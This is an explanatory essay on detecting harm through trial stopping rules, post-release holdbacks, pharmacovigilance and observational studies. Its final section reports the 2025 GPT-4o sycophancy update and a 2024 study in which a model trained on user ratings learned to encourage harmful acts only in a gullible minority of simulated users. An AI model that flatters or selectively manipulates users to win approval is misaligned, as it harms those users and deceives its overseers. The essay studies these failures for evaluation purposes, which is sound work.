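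The committee can recommend that the trial continue unchanged, that participants receive new information, that one group stop treatment, or that the whole trial stop, but the sponsor or funder decides. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, ran two trials of hormone treatment after menopause, and both ended early. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* reports that one trial stopped on its monitoring board's recommendation, while the US National Institutes of Health stopped the other.

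### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

If a drug has no effect and the committee tests for a difference once, at the end of the trial, at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. Testing repeatedly raises that chance, because the difference between the groups fluctuates as results come in and each extra test could fall when the difference happens to be large. The chance is about 14% with five equally spaced tests and about 19% with ten.

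Group-sequential boundaries fix this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. Pocock's version, from 1977, uses the same cut-off every time. O'Brien and Fleming's, from 1979, is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. The table gives the number of standard errors by which the groups must differ before the trial stops, when the committee plans five looks and tests for a difference in either direction:

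| Share of the data collected | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 40% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 60% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 80% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 100% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| Overall chance of a false alarm | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Many investigators prefer the O'Brien-Fleming boundary because it leaves the final test almost as easy to pass as if nobody had looked earlier. But for harm, it is hard to defend being so strict at early looks. At the first look, a harm of four standard errors would not cross the boundary, although chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 trials. The trial would stop under Pocock's boundary, but that boundary makes the final test harder to pass.

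Both methods fix the number of looks in advance. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) lists alternatives that don't. With alpha-spending, the committee uses up part of the 5% at each look, so it can change the timing of the looks if results come in faster than expected.

Companies that want to check their A/B tests as new data arrives can use statistical tests that stay valid however often they look. The oldest kind divides the probability of the data if the change does a given amount of harm by the probability of the data if the change has no effect, and stops the experiment when this ratio reaches 20. If the change has no effect, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, so the test has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm. Regulators use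 a related test to monitor drugs and vaccines after release.

This freedom makes each look less sensitive. A common version, the mixture sequential probability ratio test, averages the likelihood ratio over a range of possible effects. For normally distributed outcomes, it never stops a trial for a difference of less than about three standard errors, while Pocock's boundary with five looks allows stopping at 2.41.

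### A looser boundary for harm

Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Stopping for benefit requires evidence strong enough to convince doctors to adopt the treatment, and if the result is a fluke, many people will take a useless drug. To stop for harm, the committee needs only enough doubt about the treatment that it would be unfair to ask participants to continue. This lower standard matters most in prevention trials, where the participants are healthy and can do without the drug. Its drawback is that committees will stop more trials of good treatments because of chance results.

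*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues, 2002) describes such a plan for one of the two hormone trials. The boundaries for benefit and harm both followed O'Brien and Fleming, with a 2.5% chance of wrongly stopping for benefit and 5% for harm. But only breast cancer, the harm that the investigators most expected, had the full 5%. The investigators applied a Bonferroni correction to seven other outcomes, leaving about 0.7% for each. Heart disease was one of the seven, so the plan required stronger evidence to stop for harm to the heart than for benefit.

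### The Women's Health Initiative

The trial compared a combination of two hormones, oestrogen and progestin, with a placebo in 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who had not had a hysterectomy. Its primary outcome was coronary heart disease. Non-randomised studies had suggested that hormones cut the risk of heart disease by 40% to 50%, and in the trial they improved cholesterol levels. The investigators planned to follow the women for about eight and a half years.

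They also defined a global index to weigh harms against benefits. It recorded the first of eight events to occur in each woman: coronary heart disease, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, breast cancer, cancer of the womb lining, bowel cancer, a hip fracture, or death from another cause. Counting deaths alone might have missed serious illness.

The monitoring board began formal reviews in 1997. By late 1999, after five reviews, it had seen small but consistent increases in heart and blood-vessel disease, none of which crossed a monitoring boundary. It had participants informed of the increases in 2000 and again in 2001. The trial continued because the overall balance of benefits and harms was still uncertain.

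At the tenth look, on 31 May 2002, the difference in breast cancer was 3.19 standard errors in the harmful direction, beyond the boundary of 2.32. The global index also pointed to harm, at 1.62. The board recommended stopping, after an average of 5.2 years. Rossouw and colleagues report these rates per 10,000 women per year:

| Event | Hormones | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 | +7 |
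| Stroke | 29 | 21 | +8 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 | +8 |
| Breast cancer | 38 | 30 | +8 |
| Bowel cancer | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Global index | 170 | 151 | +19 |

The global index includes two kinds of event that aren't in the other rows and counts each woman only once, so it doesn't equal their sum. Over the whole trial, about one extra woman in every hundred on hormones had one of these events.

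The breast cancer result depended heavily on the choice of test. The investigators had planned in advance to use a test that gave more weight to later cases, which was sensible because cancers take years to appear. A rough calculation from the published confidence interval puts the result of an unweighted test at about 1.95 standard errors, which would not have crossed the boundary. The hormone group had fewer breast cancers in the first two years and an excess from the third year.

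Rossouw and colleagues give two confidence intervals for each result. The ordinary interval for heart disease runs from a 2% increase to a 63% increase. After correction for repeated looks at the data, it runs from a 15% reduction to a 97% increase. They relied mainly on the ordinary intervals, together with biological plausibility and agreement between outcomes and with other studies, so the case for stopping was a judgement about the whole pattern of results. Continuing was also unlikely to show a benefit for heart disease, the primary outcome, since the chance would have been below 10% even if hormones had cut it by 55% for the rest of the trial.

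The global index has weaknesses too. It counts a hip fracture the same as a death and leaves out diabetes, gallbladder disease, memory and quality of life. Many women take hormones to relieve hot flushes, and the trial wasn't designed to weigh that benefit.

### What later follow-up changed

Longer follow-up confirmed the increase in breast cancer. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* gives a long-term hazard ratio of 1.28 (interval 1.11 to 1.48) for the combined treatment. Breast cancer fell (hazard ratio 0.79) in the other trial, which gave oestrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy. The added progestin probably explains most of the difference. Neither treatment changed the overall death rate over 18 years, according to *Menopausal hormone therapy and long-term all-cause and cause-specific mortality* (Manson, Aragaki and Rossouw, 2017).

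The balance of risks also varied with age. On the combined treatment, the global index showed 12 extra events per 10,000 women per year at ages 50 to 59 and 38 at ages 70 to 79. On oestrogen alone, there were 19 fewer events in the younger group and 51 more in the older one. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, points out that most participants began treatment long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already high. The age comparisons led to the "timing hypothesis", that hormones are safer for women who start near menopause. But these are subgroup results from trials that tested many outcomes, and the age trends for oestrogen alone were significant only without correction for multiple testing.

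Doctors and patients reacted to the average result. Castanet's *FDA will remove long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* reports that prescriptions fell sharply after 2002 among women of all ages, including those in early menopause. The drugs carried a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, for over 20 years. In February 2026 the agency approved new labels for six products that removed heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the box. Heart disease and breast cancer remain among the warnings elsewhere on the label, according to Shaw Local's *FDA removes menopause hormone therapy warning after 20 years* (2026). The agency justified the change partly by lower death rates among women who start hormones within ten years of menopause (FDA, 2026). Other experts, including some whose research led to the warning, dispute the broader health claims for hormones.

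*Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment* reports that the decision to stop also strongly influenced a hormone trial in Estonia, which had finished recruiting 1,823 women only six months earlier.

### Why whole-trial rules miss a harmed minority

The boundaries described so far apply to the average effect, so they can miss harm to a minority of participants. Adam and colleagues simulated a trial with 2,000 participants and one interim analysis halfway through, using an O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 2.37 standard errors. The treatment harmed a minority and had no effect on anyone else. When the minority was a tenth of the participants, the trial stopped early less than 20% of the time, even if the treatment worsened their outcome by one standard deviation.

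At the halfway analysis, the trial includes 100 people from the harmed group, 50 on each treatment. Among them the harm averages five standard errors, so a test restricted to this group would almost always stop the trial. Averaged over all 1,000 people, the same harm is about 1.6 standard errors. If the treatment also helps the majority, the trial is even less likely to stop.

If a committee knows which participants are at risk, it can test for harm in that group. Adam and colleagues designed CLASH (Causal Latent Analysis for Stopping Heterogeneously) for cases where the committee doesn't know. The method works in two stages at each interim analysis.

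First, a model such as a causal forest uses people's recorded traits to estimate how much the treatment harms each participant. It makes each estimate without using that person's own outcome, so that the second stage doesn't count the same bad luck twice. The method then turns the estimated harm *τᵢ* and its standard error *sᵢ* into a weight,

*wᵢ* = 1 − Φ((δ − *τᵢ*)/*sᵢ*),

where δ is the smallest harm that investigators care about and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The weight is roughly the probability that the treatment harms this person by at least δ. If δ is 0.1, someone with an estimated harm of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.98. Someone with an estimated harm of zero gets 0.31 if the standard error is 0.2, but only 0.02 once more data have reduced it to 0.05.

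In the second stage, analysts run their usual stopping test, applying this weight to each person. As the sample grows, the test comes to depend almost entirely on the harmed group. If nobody is harmed, the weights shrink towards zero, and so does the test statistic. This guarantee holds for large samples but is not exact in small ones.

### How well CLASH works

Adam and colleagues simulated trials with 4,000 participants, three looks at the data and a group, 12.5% of participants, that the treatment could harm. CLASH stopped the trials significantly more often than whole-trial tests when the group was harmed, and no more often when it wasn't. For large harms, it did as well as a test that used the group's true membership. It had little advantage with only 200 participants or with 500 recorded traits. In simulations of the time until an event such as remission, with 2,000 participants, no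 method detected harm to groups smaller than a quarter of the participants.

They also replayed an A/B test of a software update on 500,000 users in eight regions, checking a measure of bad user experience after every 20,000 users. In the full data, the update made user experience much worse in one region, slightly worse in three and better in two. CLASH stopped the experiment after 40,000 users, and the whole-trial test stopped it after 60,000. The gap was smaller on average when the researchers shuffled the order of the users 1,000 times. CLASH then stopped after an average of 57,200 users, about 11% fewer than the whole-trial test's 64,420.

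Like other subgroup search methods, CLASH can find a harmed group only through recorded traits, and only if investigators have chosen and measured the harmful outcome.

### Stopping for everyone, for some, or for no one

When a test suggests that a treatment harms a minority, investigators can stop the trial for everyone, stop it only for the harmed group, or continue. Adam and colleagues would consider stopping for everyone if the harm is as serious as death, and stopping only for the harmed group if the harm is mild, such as an app that starts slowly on some devices. They would consider continuing if the harm is small compared with the possible benefit, such as headaches from a drug that might cure cancer.

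Stopping a trial for only one group lets others keep a treatment that may help them, but investigators have to identify the group from early data, which can mislead them. After 40,000 users had been included in the software update trial, separate tests for each region showed significant harm in Region 6 and significant benefit in Region 4. In the full data, the update had no clear effect in Region 6 and did slight harm in Region 4. CLASH's weights correctly pointed to harm in Regions 1 and 2. If investigators withdraw the wrong group, they also stop collecting the data that could reveal the mistake.

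Withdrawing a group also distorts the trial's estimate of the average effect, because later data come only from the people who remain. When Adam and colleagues stopped the software test in Region 1 alone, the estimated overall harm fell from 0.11 to 0.03. Giving Region 1 users extra weight, to restore their share of the population, raised the estimate back to 0.10.

The oestrogen-alone trial shows how hard the choice can be even with a trait as simple as age. The National Institutes of Health stopped the trial because of an increase in strokes, which was no smaller in younger women. The global index later favoured younger women, but continuing the trial for them would have meant asking them to accept a known risk of stroke in the hope of benefits that were still uncertain.

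## Watching for harm after release

A trial's comparison group usually disappears once a product goes on general release. If a company gives a new version to all its users and complaints rise by 5% over the next year, the new version may have caused the increase, or people may have become more willing to complain. Investigators could see that the dengue vaccine's harm peaked in the third year only because they still had a placebo group to compare with the vaccinated children.

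### Keeping some people on the old version

After releasing a new version, a company can keep a randomly chosen set of users, called a holdback group, on the old one. Analysts can then compare them with everyone else, as they would in a trial, for as long as the company runs both versions.

The size of the smaller group limits what analysts can detect. If a service with 10 million users withholds a new version from 1% of them, the smaller group has 100,000 people. For a harm that normally affects 1 person in 1,000, the service would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 1.28 per 1,000. With an even split, it would have the same chance of detecting a rise to about 1.06, but half the users would go without the new version.

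Long comparisons matter most when an effect changes direction over time. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected examples at a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. In one example, Facebook switched off some of the quality signals in its ranking of posts, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more items, so a test that ended then would have suggested that the signals reduced activity. After two years, they were less active than other users.

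Such reversals seem to be rare. Netflix researchers examined 200 A/B tests and found that the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. But there is little systematic evidence over longer periods, because few companies run long experiments and teams usually stop a test early if the first results are very bad. The evidence also concerns measures that companies already track, such as daily active users, so nobody can use it to estimate how often a product slowly damages people's sleep.

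Holdbacks cost money because engineers have to maintain two versions, and the people held back miss any improvement. *SQR* (2018), a guide to releasing online changes in stages, warns that most long holdbacks end without anyone learning anything. It recommends them for a clear purpose, for example when users need time to discover a feature, or when a large early gain affects the company's financial forecasts. Suspecting a specific slow harm seems an equally good reason.

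Some companies withhold a whole series of changes from the same users. This can reveal small harms that add up, as they did in the shop example, but not which changes caused them.

If everyone must eventually get the intervention, organisers can introduce it to different areas at different times, in random order, as happened in the RTS,S malaria vaccine pilots in three African countries. Areas still waiting serve as the comparison. A harm that takes two years to appear will be hard to detect if the last areas wait only six months, because after that analysts can only compare areas with longer and shorter exposure.

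Some people will refuse both designs, often with good reason. A company can't defend leaving a random 1% of its users with a known security flaw. Doctors may also object to withholding a treatment they believe in, as many did before CAST, although patients on placebo in that trial were less likely to die than those given the drugs.

### Counting reports of harm

Drug regulators rarely have a randomised comparison after approval. They rely heavily on spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or manufacturer tells them about a suspected reaction. Raw counts of these reports can mislead. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary drug, gives the example of two human painkillers. Paracetamol had 727 reports in 2024 and meloxicam had 10, probably because far more people take paracetamol.

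Disproportionality analysis gets around the missing number of users by asking whether an event makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. Here is an invented database:

| | Reports naming the event | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |
| All other products | 200 | 39,800 | 40,000 |

The event accounts for 2.5% of the product's reports and 0.5% of the reports on everything else. The proportional reporting ratio is therefore

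(25/1,000) / (200/40,000) = 2.5% / 0.5% = 5,

with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3 to 7.5. *Assessment of safety profile of secukinumab in real-world scenario*, a study of reports on a psoriasis drug, counted a ratio above 2 as significant if the lower end of its confidence interval was above 1. By that rule, the event in the example is a signal.

A ratio of 5 does not mean that the product makes the event five times as likely. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that these databases contain nothing about people who took a product and had no health problem. The 25 reports in the example would amount to one report per 40,000 users if a million people took the product, and one per 2,000 if 50,000 did, but the ratio would be 5 either way.

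The ratio also depends on the product's other reports. If the product caused a harmless rash that led to 1,500 more reports, the event would make up 25 of 2,500 reports, or 1%. The ratio would fall to 2 and the signal would disappear, although just as many people had the event.

Many reactions go unreported. This wouldn't change the ratio if the same share went unreported for every event and product, but people are more likely to report a reaction they have just read about. If a newspaper story prompted 25 extra reports of the event, the event would account for 50 of 1,025 reports and the ratio would rise to about 9.8. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* adds that lawsuits and regulatory action can also affect reporting, and that patients, doctors and manufacturers sometimes report the same case separately.

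Small counts are another problem. If a rarely used drug had only ten reports and one of them was of this event, the ratio would be 20. Bayesian versions of the method reduce such ratios until more reports arrive.

According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, reporting ratios have a moderate to weak correlation with the risks found in proper comparisons. One study of 15 drug-reaction pairs found a significant correlation, but *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* points out that its investigators chose pairs that already had good evidence of harm. The ratio is useful for deciding what to investigate next, but it shouldn't be used to tell a patient how dangerous a drug is.

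### Testing health records again and again

Health records show who received a product and what happened to them afterwards, whether or not anyone suspected a connection. In 1990 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health care organisations set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink to study vaccines using such records. The Datalink added rapid cycle analysis in 2005, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of the method. With this method, analysts test for harm repeatedly as new records arrive, instead of waiting until they have enough for a full study.

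They commonly use the maximised sequential probability ratio test. The older sequential test described for A/B tests compares "no effect" with one stated amount of harm. The maximised version uses whichever amount of harm fits the data best, so analysts don't have to guess it in advance. If they expected μ cases by a certain date and have seen a larger number, *c*, the best-fitting estimate is that the risk is *c*/μ times normal. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

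*c* × ln(*c*/μ) − (*c* − μ).

Analysts set a threshold for this number that keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole monitoring period. If they plan to monitor until they would expect 20 cases even if the intervention were harmless, the threshold is about 3.6. Suppose they would expect four such cases by now. Ten cases give a value of 3.16, so monitoring continues, while eleven give 4.13 and raise a signal. If they tested only once, at this point, they would need only nine cases for significance at the 5% level.

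Analysts can estimate the expected number of events from background rates, which *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes comparing each month with event rates after vaccination. They can also use people who received a different product, or the same people in a later period when the product should no longer have an effect. The calculation usually assumes that old records stay the same between tests, according to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*. But a hospital may add or correct a diagnosis weeks later.

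The Datalink's monitoring found a problem with a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Its researchers then compared 83,107 children aged 12 to 23 months who received this vaccine with 376,354 who had separate injections of the chickenpox vaccine and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine on the same day. Seizures 7 to 10 days later were about twice as common with the combined vaccine (relative risk 1.98, interval 1.43 to 2.73), or roughly one extra fever-related seizure for every 2,300 children. Such seizures are frightening but rarely do lasting damage, and parents could avoid the extra risk by accepting one more injection. In 2008 the US advisory committee on immunisation stopped recommending the combined vaccine over separate ones.

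### Searching thousands of diagnoses

Repeated testing works for harms that analysts have already listed. To look for others, they can use the tree-based scan statistic, which searches a whole hierarchy of diagnoses. The broadest level might be disorders of the nervous system, which branch into smaller groups and finally into single diagnoses. The method calculates the same likelihood ratio at every level, so it can find a large increase in one diagnosis or small increases across several related ones. An invented example shows why this helps:

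| Inflammation of | Cases expected | Cases seen | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facial nerve | 3 | 6 | 1.16 |
| The optic nerve | 4 | 7 | 0.92 |
| Nerves in the arm | 4 | 8 | 1.55 |
| Any of these | 11 | 21 | 3.58 |

The three diagnoses stand out only when they are grouped together. If all the extra cases had been in the arm, that one diagnosis would have stood out more than the group.

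To correct for testing thousands of diagnoses and groups, analysts repeat the whole search on many simulated datasets in which the product has no effect, and record the highest value in the tree each time. If 99 of 9,999 simulations produce a value at least as high as the one in the real data, the p-value is 100/10,000, or 0.01. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this accounts for the overlap between groups. Analysts can search other records this way, including complaints in an AI assistant's chat logs, if they can sort them into a hierarchy.

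### Using impossible effects to find bias

Using millions of records reduces chance error but not bias. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the Datalink's developers learned this when they tested their method on a known risk. Earlier studies had led them to expect fewer seizures after the newer, acellular whooping cough vaccine than after the older whole-cell one, but in their data the older vaccine appeared safer. The comparison was distorted by large changes in recorded seizure rates over time, most likely because the sites had become better at collecting data.

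In that case the developers already knew roughly what the answer should be. When nobody knows, analysts can use a negative control, an outcome the product can't plausibly affect but the same bias would. Traffic injuries are a possible negative control for a vaccine. If vaccinated people have 20% fewer of them, the likely reason is that cautious people are more willing to get vaccinated.

Bias of this kind can hide harm. Suppose the same study finds that blood clots are equally common in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, a risk ratio of 1. If the difference in caution lowers the risk of clots as much as it lowers the risk of traffic injuries, the vaccine's real risk ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25. But caution may prevent car crashes without preventing blood clots, so analysts use many negative controls when they can and check how much the results typically differ from 1. If ratios of 1.3 are common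 among outcomes that the vaccine can't affect, a ratio of 1.3 for heart attacks is weak evidence of harm.

### The dispute over hospital readmissions

In 2010 the US Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Under it, Medicare, the public health insurance scheme that covers most older Americans, began in October 2012 to cut payments to hospitals if too many patients returned within 30 days of discharge. The programme began with patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. *Improving implementation of evidence‐based therapies for heart failure* notes that it affected nearly all US hospitals, which left researchers with few ways to form a comparison group.

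*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that between 2006 and 2014 readmissions, the program's headline metric, fell from 18.9% to 16.0% after heart attacks, from 23.0% to 21.4% after heart failure and from 17.4% to 16.5% after pneumonia. Some critics suspected that hospitals were just keeping returning patients "under observation" without formally admitting them. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* counted those patients too and found almost the same result. After the program was announced, the yearly trend in readmissions improved by 0.39 percentage points with these patients included and by 0.41 without them.

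A more serious worry was that hospitals would turn away people who needed to be admitted. Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality*, studied 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals. Readmissions, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 20.0% before the programme to 18.4% once penalties began. Deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%, and deaths within a year from 31.3% to 36.3%. But the hospitals had volunteered to join a quality registry, so they may not be typical. The before-and-after figures also include any rise in deaths that was already under way.

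Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, dealt with both problems by using national data on 8.3 million hospital stays and allowing for the earlier trend. They divided ten years into four equal periods, two before the programme and two after. The table gives the change in deaths within 30 days of discharge from each period to the next, in percentage points:

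| Condition | Between the two periods before the programme | After the announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.15 |

Deaths after heart failure and pneumonia rose faster once the programme began. The increase came mainly from people who died without returning to hospital, which would be expected if hospitals were turning patients away. IDSE's *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the programme may have led to 10,000 extra deaths in five years, if it was the cause.

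Khera and colleagues used almost the same national data and found no evidence of harm. They calculated death rates for each month, fitted a straight line to each stage of the programme, and tested whether the slope changed when Congress acted or when penalties began. Deaths after discharge for heart failure had been rising since 2007, three years before the programme. The death rate rose by 0.004 percentage points a month before Congress acted, 0.010 afterwards, and 0.006 once penalties began. Neither change in slope was statistically significant.

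For heart failure, the results of the two national studies conflict less than their conclusions do. Khera and colleagues' confidence interval for the first change in slope runs from −0.002 to 0.015 points a month. At the upper limit, the average over the next 30 months would be about 0.22 points above the earlier trend, which is the same excess that Wadhera and colleagues found. Khera and colleagues therefore couldn't rule out that amount of harm.

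The pneumonia results do conflict. By the same calculation, the excess after the announcement could be at most about 0.03 points, compared with the 0.22 that Wadhera and colleagues found. Khera and colleagues found that pneumonia deaths were already rising before the programme, while Wadhera and colleagues found them almost flat. The two teams used different statistical methods to adjust for patients' illnesses and started their baselines nine months apart. Either difference could affect the estimated trend before the programme, and therefore the estimated size of any later excess.

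Results also depend on when researchers start counting deaths. Between 2006 and 2014, the share of pneumonia patients who died in hospital fell from 5.3% to 4.0%, while the share who died in the 30 days after discharge rose from 7.6% to 8.6%. The share who died in either period stayed at about 13.2%, so some deaths may have moved from hospital to home. When Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant excess for any of the three conditions after penalties began. They argue that a shift of deaths from hospital to home could explain their main result only if it sped up just when the programme began. They also acknowledge that hospitals may have started treating milder cases without admitting them, leaving admitted patients sicker on average.

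A third approach is to compare hospitals that faced stronger and weaker incentives from the penalties, as Atul Gupta (2021) did in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*. National trends affect both groups, so they should largely cancel out. He found that the hospitals' responses to the penalties accounted for two thirds of the fall in readmissions and also reduced deaths from heart attacks. This is good evidence against harm to heart attack patients, for whom Wadhera and colleagues also found no excess deaths. It doesn't settle whether people with heart failure were harmed, and the comparison would miss any harm that was equal at all hospitals.

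The evidence so far is too weak to show either that the programme caused thousands of deaths or that it was safe for heart failure patients. More records won't help much, because the studies already cover most of the relevant population. If Congress had phased in the penalties at randomly chosen groups of hospitals, comparing death rates between groups could have given a much clearer answer.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

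Even a randomised comparison can be falsely reassuring if it ends too soon. In the 1930s Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, started the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study to prevent delinquency among boys from working-class areas near Boston. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes its design. Psychologists sorted 650 boys into 325 pairs, matched on 142 traits, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get help. From 1939 to 1945 counsellors visited the treated boys about twice a month, tutored them, took them on trips and advised their families. The boys took part for an average of five and a half years. In 1942 wartime shortages forced the study to drop some boys along with their partners, leaving 253 pairs.

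Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. In the late 1970s Joan McCord traced the men again, when their average age was 47. About two thirds of the treated men who answered her questions said the programme had helped them. Yet the treated men were more likely than the comparison group to have committed at least two crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, and to have high blood pressure or heart trouble. They also had less prestigious jobs, and more of them had died before age 35.

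The men's praise is consistent with the bad results. A man can remember a kind counsellor and credit him with whatever went well later, but he can't know how his life would have gone without the visits. McCord could estimate the average difference only because Cabot's team had kept a comparison group and she could still find almost all of its members.

In 1999 Dishion, McCord and Poulin reported that the harm was concentrated among boys counsellors had sent to summer camp more than once. They suggested that troubled boys at the camps had encouraged each other's bad behaviour, much as in the English youth programme. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the main comparison, because counsellors did not choose the campers at random and may have sent the boys they were already most worried about.

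Welsh and colleagues searched death records through 2017, 72 years after the programme ended. By then 231 of the treated men and 215 of the others had died. Eighteen of the treated men and 14 of the others had died before age 40, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers concluded that the earlier harm to survival had not persisted, and suggested that it might have been a one-off finding.

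However, their data don't rule out a lasting harm. When nearly everyone in a study has died, the two groups will have similar numbers of deaths even if one group died younger. The death rate over time is more informative, and it was 18% higher among the treated men, with a confidence interval from 2% lower to 41% higher. Welsh and colleagues also examined only deaths, so their results don't test McCord's findings on crime, drinking and mental illness.

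## Testing AI assistants on outcomes beyond user approval

Users of an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT that answers requests in ordinary language, can praise something that harms them, as the Cambridge-Somerville men did. Companies that run these assistants rely heavily on signs of approval, such as how often users press a thumbs-up button, which of two answers they prefer, and how much they use the product. An assistant can do well on all of these by telling people what they want to hear.

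### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

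OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not cover sycophancy |
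| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model behaves in practice | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the assistant, but their tests weren't yet part of the release process. The company also hadn't specifically asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh favourable test results against a vague unease among people who knew its models well. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

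The training helps explain why the A/B test was of so little use. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more of the answers that score well. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the part of the score that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just targeted, so a good result was weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way.

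OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had decided the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to test future models for sycophancy before release and to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish each update's known limitations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, OpenAI said it would also give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction might catch flattery that users tire of, but not flattery they continue to enjoy.

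OpenAI started testing for sycophancy. Its system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety tests published in August 2025, gives the main version a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% rarer with GPT-5 among free users and 75% rarer among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have improved less on kinds of flattery that the score misses. *When AI Gives Advice*, an outside study of advice on wellbeing from 2025, is consistent with some improvement, since experts rated GPT-4o above GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for later models.

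The promise to block launches is harder to check from outside. A system card lists a model's scores, but OpenAI's mistake in April 2025 was in how it weighed good scores against its testers' doubts.

### When the people harmed give good ratings

In the stroke example, analysts who knew which subgroup to check could find the harm, because a stroke is bad for anyone. But an AI assistant can harm people by giving them something they like. Someone who wants encouragement to start drinking again, for example, may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that provides it. If analysts compared approval ratings across subgroups, the people harmed would appear to have benefited most.

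Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training on approval could produce this result. They started with a small Meta model that already behaved safely in almost all their tests, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most of the simulated users approved of sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", approved of being encouraged. Each conversation began with background about the user, and for gameable users this implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The researchers repeatedly trained the model to give more replies that users liked.

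Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and kept giving everyone else suitable advice. It learned this even when the background didn't mention that anyone was gullible, so other differences between the users were enough for the model to tell them apart.

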